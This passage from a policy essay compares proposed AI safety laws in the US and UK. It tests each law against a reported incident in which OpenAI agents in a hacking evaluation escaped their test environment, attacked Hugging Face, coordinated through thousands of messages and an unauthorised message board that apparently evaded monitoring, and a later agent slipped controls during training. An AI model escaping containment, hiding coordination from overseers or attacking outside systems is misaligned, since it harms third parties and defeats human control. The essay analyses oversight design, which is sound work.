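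Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer periodically. A developer could pay its evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

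The bill's power to stop a model is much narrower than ARI's. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. It would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Even then, the department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The bill would forbid every other federal agency from suspending development, release or internal use.

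California uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but there they mostly determine what a developer has to consider and write down. When they are the condition for stopping work, a model that might kill 40 people can stay in use. The restriction on other agencies is easier to understand after the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company that has just spent months in court against one department has good reason to want a single agency and an independent judge. That can justify the judge, but it is a poor argument for such a high threshold.

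On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed five principles for legislation. As Mynavi News summarises them, developers would assess risks before training or internal use as well as before release, and would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Officials could stop training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, or that fell short of safety standards for a model's level of ability. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, whereas the draft bill would override some of their laws.

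Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, liked the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had lobbied for, the October draft, contained none of this. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities, so Bullock's prediction will be easy to check once a bill along these lines exists.

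### The bipartisan bill in Congress

The most important bipartisan text is a Senate draft that, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so it would adapt well to new dangers but give an engineer setting up a test very little direction unless a regulator published more detailed guidance.

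Two days after Stan's article, ARI (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked that the government, not the companies, write binding standards, and that Congress not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A duty of care only partly meets the first request, because it lets the developer make the first judgement of what is safe enough.

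The bill looked close to success in September. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill within days. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites it as an example of the bills from both parties that would require developers to adopt a risk-based framework.

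Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. President Trump favours what he calls self-policing, and the accord he signed with six technology executives in September relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law is therefore possible in 2027 only if many Republicans support it or the president changes his mind.

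The three proposals with the most detail compare as follows.

| | Commons committee | ARI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Designated high-risk systems | Compute and training spending | Very large models, plus AI revenue or research spending |
| Who writes the duties | Ministers set the limits; the regulator enforces them | Developers, above a federal minimum | Mostly developers, in their safety plans |
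| Revision | After any material change in a system | On a fixed cycle, upwards only | Probably by the developer |
| Checking | Independent evaluators with guaranteed access | Government examiners, later joined by private ones | Registered evaluators whom the developer may pay |
| Stop power | The regulator, including for training and tests | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | A judge, at one department's request |

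### Where the British government stands

Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about AI on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read from a letter in which AISI said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

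Burnham wants international agreement on four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The technology should be kept from criminals and other bad actors. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on these aims while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

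The second and third aims overlap with the gaps the committee identified, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces no bill on frontier AI. Instead, the government asks companies to be transparent, offers them AISI's help with evaluations, and sets up a Cabinet committee under the prime minister. It therefore still relies on the voluntary cooperation that the Commons committee had called insufficient 12 days earlier. The government has not rejected the Commons committee's bill, and governments normally reply to such reports within about two months.

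The UK government intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would place duties on potential targets of attacks but would not set rules for how AI developers test their models. The Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

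A British statute cannot solve the problem of jurisdiction alone, and an international agreement would help. But leaders would not sign the compact until a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, models will be able to complete tasks eight times as long by then.

### Five designs and one attack

The table tests five laws as if each had been in force on 1 July 2026 and had applied to OpenAI wherever it ran its evaluation. The fixed ban is the strict wording discussed earlier, which forbids anyone to test a model's hacking ability while the model can reach an outside system. The adjustable requirement consists of the four invented clauses on isolating models under test. California's SB 53, which was in force on that date, represents developer-written frameworks. Every answer is an inference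 from each law's wording and the published facts, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of them.

| Design | Required beforehand | Who would have known | Could anyone prove a breach? | Could anyone halt the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban | No route to any outside system | The public, once OpenAI disclosed its part | Yes, from the attack itself | Only a court, after the attack |
| Adjustable requirement | Approved list of systems, blocked connections, attempts to break out | The authority, within 24 hours of OpenAI noticing | Probably, from the records or the attack | OpenAI within 15 minutes of noticing; officials only if the statute let them |
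| Developer-written framework | Whatever OpenAI had promised | Possibly no official | Only if OpenAI broke a promise | No |
| Commons committee's model | Safety claims that outsiders had checked | The regulator, through an incident report | Probably, if a claim about containment was unfounded | Yes in law, with difficulty outside Britain |
| Anthropic's bill | Risk tests, a safety plan, periodic outside reviews | The Department of Commerce, if the incident counted as major | Only if OpenAI broke the plan or failed to report | Probably not |

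Probably none of the five proposals would have stopped the attack while it was happening. The attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI identified its own agents a week after it ended. The 15-minute deadline for OpenAI to stop a test would have started to run only on 20 July. For this incident, the duties that applied before the evaluation began therefore matter far more than any power to halt it.

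A violation of the fixed ban would be easy to prove. A prosecutor would need little beyond OpenAI's own account, which shows that agents in a hacking evaluation reached an outside company. But before July, an inspector who could only enforce the ban could not have known about the open route, and OpenAI may not have known either. The ban also would not have applied to the September incident, because it covers only tests and that agent was in a training run.

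The adjustable requirement would have required people to try to break out of the environment before the evaluation, and that test had the best chance of preventing the attack. The case also exposes two faults in the four clauses. First, they control which systems a model may contact but not what it does to them. If OpenAI had put Hugging Face on its approved list, as a developer that downloads models from there might, the contact itself would have been legal. Second, the clauses don't mention agents communicating with one another, although more than 70,000 messages and files passed between agents that OpenAI believed were isolated. An authority could add both points and extend the clauses to training. The CMA took about eight months after designating Google to write its first requirement for the company. At that pace, the new text would have arrived in March 2027, long after the September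 incident.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whose agents were responsible. An authority with a list of designated developers could have taken the simpler step of writing the same day to each of the five to ten leading American developers and telling them to search their logs. OpenAI might have found its agents a few days earlier, and Anthropic might have discovered its own intrusions before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

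California's definition of a critical incident would probably exclude the loss of control, because nobody seems to have been hurt and no catastrophic risk seems to have materialised. The unauthorised message board might count as deception to get around monitoring, but the state would have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that the law did not require it to report anything.

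The Commons committee's model is the only one of the five that expressly lets a regulator pause both tests and training, so it would have covered the events of July and September. It would have been most useful after 20 July, when OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. A regulator could have kept the work on hold until independent evaluators had checked the repairs. It is unclear whether the regulator could enforce that order against a company in California, though threatening to suspend ChatGPT in Britain would put some pressure on OpenAI.

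Anthropic's bill would be hard to apply to the July failures because its threshold for harm is high. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill's test is imminent risk rather than past damage, so the department could argue that 700 cooperating agents inside a company on which many software developers depend might have done much more harm. But a judge would find it hard to call a billion-dollar loss imminent, because METR found that the agents seemed mostly focused on how their evaluation was scored, and the attack was over by 20 July.

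### Combining a minimum with adjustable duties

Several proposals combine both approaches. ARI would list the kinds of risk in the statute and let a regulator raise the standards for each. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a bill with heavier duties for riskier systems and outright bans on some uses, such as subliminal techniques. The superintelligence bills in both countries also attach adjustable requirements to a ban.

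The July case shows what combining the two approaches could add. A statute might forbid anyone to run a hacking test without first trying to break out of the test environment and recording the result. The rule is short enough for an engineer to remember, and it would bind small fine-tuners as well as OpenAI. A regulator could then tell the largest developers how to do the check, how often to repeat it and how to monitor agents that work in groups. If the regulator was slow or under political pressure, the statutory minimum would still apply. This minimum would also ease the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

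A law that combines adjustable requirements with fixed bans can contradict itself. For example, a requirement might let a developer's models download software from an approved server while a strictly worded ban makes the same connection illegal. The statute would need to say which text prevails, and whether a developer that followed its requirement could still be sued. ARI says compliance should never give immunity, and Amodei agrees in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Denying immunity keeps developers careful beyond what the rules require, but it makes the law less predictable for them.

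ARI's rule that standards can only rise would make bad requirements harder to fix. Suppose a minimum standard required developers to shut down a test within 15 minutes, and drills later showed that shutting down so quickly destroyed the records investigators needed. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical standard if the public was no less safe as a result, but the regulator would have to demonstrate that, and a campaign group could challenge the evidence in court. A cautious regulator might therefore leave the bad requirement in place. Some protection against backsliding is clearly worthwhile, given how easily developers can weaken their own frameworks, but requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for any relaxation would probably provide most of that protection.

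The expiry date would force Congress to review the law after nine years, which is useful because nobody knows what AI will be like by then. But if Congress were deadlocked that year, every federal duty would end at once. It would be safer to let the regulator's power to write new requirements expire and keep the statutory minimum in force.

A combined law also needs nearly everything that each approach needs alone, including a legislature willing to write good prohibitions and a regulator with enough expert staff. With a small budget, the regulator might never get beyond the minimum, and developers could come to treat the minimum as all the law requires.

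### Objections from both sides

President Trump is the most important opponent of regulation. He regards AI as critical to global competition and the American stock market, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Opponents of the proposals can make a reasonable case from the summer's events. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing facts and paused valuable work within weeks, faster than any regulator in this field has acted. A law might have made the companies more guarded, because their lawyers would have worried about penalties.

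That argument would be more convincing if the pauses had worked. OpenAI resumed when it judged itself ready, and another agent got past its controls in September. But the worry about candour is fair, and ARI's blueprint would partly address it by barring penalties for a truthful disclosure alone.

Regulation could also protect the richest companies from competition. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK...* points out that OpenAI, which now supports mandatory rules for the largest developers, could pay for independent testing far more easily than a smaller rival. High thresholds reduce this problem, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator, but the problem remains for a company just above ARI's $100 million threshold.

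Competition with China worries people on both sides of the debate. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first, but he thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The length of the delay depends on the duty. A break-out check might delay an evaluation by days, whereas the wait of 60 to 90 days that he proposes could slow a developer's whole research programme.

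People who want a ban think all of these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the American superintelligence bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, answered Amodei's essay by repeating that the law must forbid AI too powerful for humans to control. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

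Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, go further, arguing, according to Common Dreams, that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Developers would then carry on as before, with official approval. This is a serious problem for any design that requires someone to certify a model as safe, including the Commons committee's. It is also a problem for Anthropic's bill, which requires someone to predict an imminent catastrophe before anyone can act.

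The difficulty of judging how dangerous a model is matters less for duties about conduct. An inspector does not need to make that judgement to find out whether a developer tried to break out of its own test environment. A ban on superintelligence still faces the difficulty, since somebody has to decide in time which systems are too powerful to control. A general halt to frontier training would avoid that judgement but would give up the benefits of systems that might have been safe.

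Evaluators may also get less access than they are legally entitled to. According to thezvi, developers that agreed to give evaluators employee-like access have not fully done so, because they have trade secrets to protect. A statute could give evaluators a right to see unredacted records and require them to keep the contents secret. Without that right, an evaluator in OpenAI's offices in July might have known no more about the agents' message board than OpenAI did.
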